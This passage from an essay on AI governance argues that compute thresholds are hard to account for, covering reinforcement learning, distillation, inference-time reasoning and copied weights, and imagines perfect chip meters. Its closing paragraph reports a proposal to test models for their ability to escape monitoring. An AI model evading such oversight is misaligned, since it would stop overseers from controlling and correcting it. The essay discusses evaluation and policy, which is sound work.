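This gives 4.2 years if requirements fall three-fold a year, 2.6 years at six-fold and 1.7 at sixteen-fold, assuming the cluster doesn't grow and its owner learns the new methods. Sastry and colleagues accept that limits on compute may only delay the spread of a capability, and want society to use the time to prepare defences. The IAEA, by contrast, can hope to keep the same barrier in place indefinitely, because it does not expect a bomb to need less plutonium every year.

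### What belongs in the total

A material balance adds up because a gram of plutonium can only be in one place. Compute doesn't have this property, and the ways developers now use it make it even harder to account for.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest case. An inspector would miss it by measuring only the first stage of training, or only pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use this loss to help set common limits on their models. Kaplan replied that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Testing conditions varied, so the exact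 gaps mean little, but the direction is clear. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The obvious remedy is to count both stages, as the European and Californian rules do. This is harder than it sounds, because developers run the model both to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning and to answer customers. An inspector would need to know what the answers were for to tell the two uses apart.

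Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, is a deeper problem. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses its outputs to train ten smaller ones, each with 5 × 10²⁴. Leaving aside the operations needed to produce the outputs, the chips have performed a total of 10²⁶. If only its own training run counts, each small model is below the European threshold. If the large model's training counts too, each small model has a total of 5.5 × 10²⁵, and the ten together have 5.5 × 10²⁶, more than five times what the chips performed.

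If a rule divided the large model's compute among the ten, each model's total would fall whenever the company trained another. Ho and colleagues avoided the question by excluding distilled models from their estimate, since compute outside the final run might have influenced those models' capabilities. A regulator can't exclude these models. And if the outputs came from another company's model, the compute behind them would not appear in the developer's accounts.

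Developers also use more compute after training. A model with 405 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering, it performs a hundred times as many and may solve a harder problem, but its training compute stays the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute during use all arrived within a few months, around when capabilities began to improve faster. This makes their effects hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's measures, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

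Single training runs are also a small part of what a large company computes. Even a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost only about 1.4% of You's figure for Anthropic's quarterly spending. A threshold for single runs does not limit the rest of a company's computing, however accurately inspectors measure each run.

### If every chip had a perfect meter

Only some of these failures come from poor instruments. One way to tell which is to imagine that every AI chip had a meter that all governments trusted and that recorded each operation and the job it belonged to.

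| Difficulty | With perfect meters | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operations leave no residue | Solved from the day the meters start | Any record of earlier runs |
| A finished model does not reveal its compute | Solved for models trained on metered chips | The history of older models |
| Weights can be copied | Unchanged | Security before a leak, since nothing can undo one |
| Capability needs less compute each year | Unchanged | A way to decide where the threshold should be |
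| One run can contribute to many models | Each run measured correctly | An agreed rule for sharing out the total |

Governments could resolve the last row without any new discovery by agreeing on a rule for distillation, much as American accountants eventually agreed on which losses to record separately from MUF. Any rule applied consistently would be better than none. But neither more accurate figures nor a better definition would stop copying or falling requirements.

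Anthropic has responded by relying less on compute as a measure. Besides its compute allocation, it has begun to report how much of its AI research AI itself performs and how well its staff can oversee AI agents. Kaplan proposes limits that combine these kinds of measurements with tests of a model's capabilities and of its ability to escape monitoring. A dangerous model should fail such tests whether its training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²³, so they should remain useful as the compute needed to train one falls. But a company can test a model only after at least partly training it, when the weights can already be copied, whereas a limit on compute can apply before training begins.
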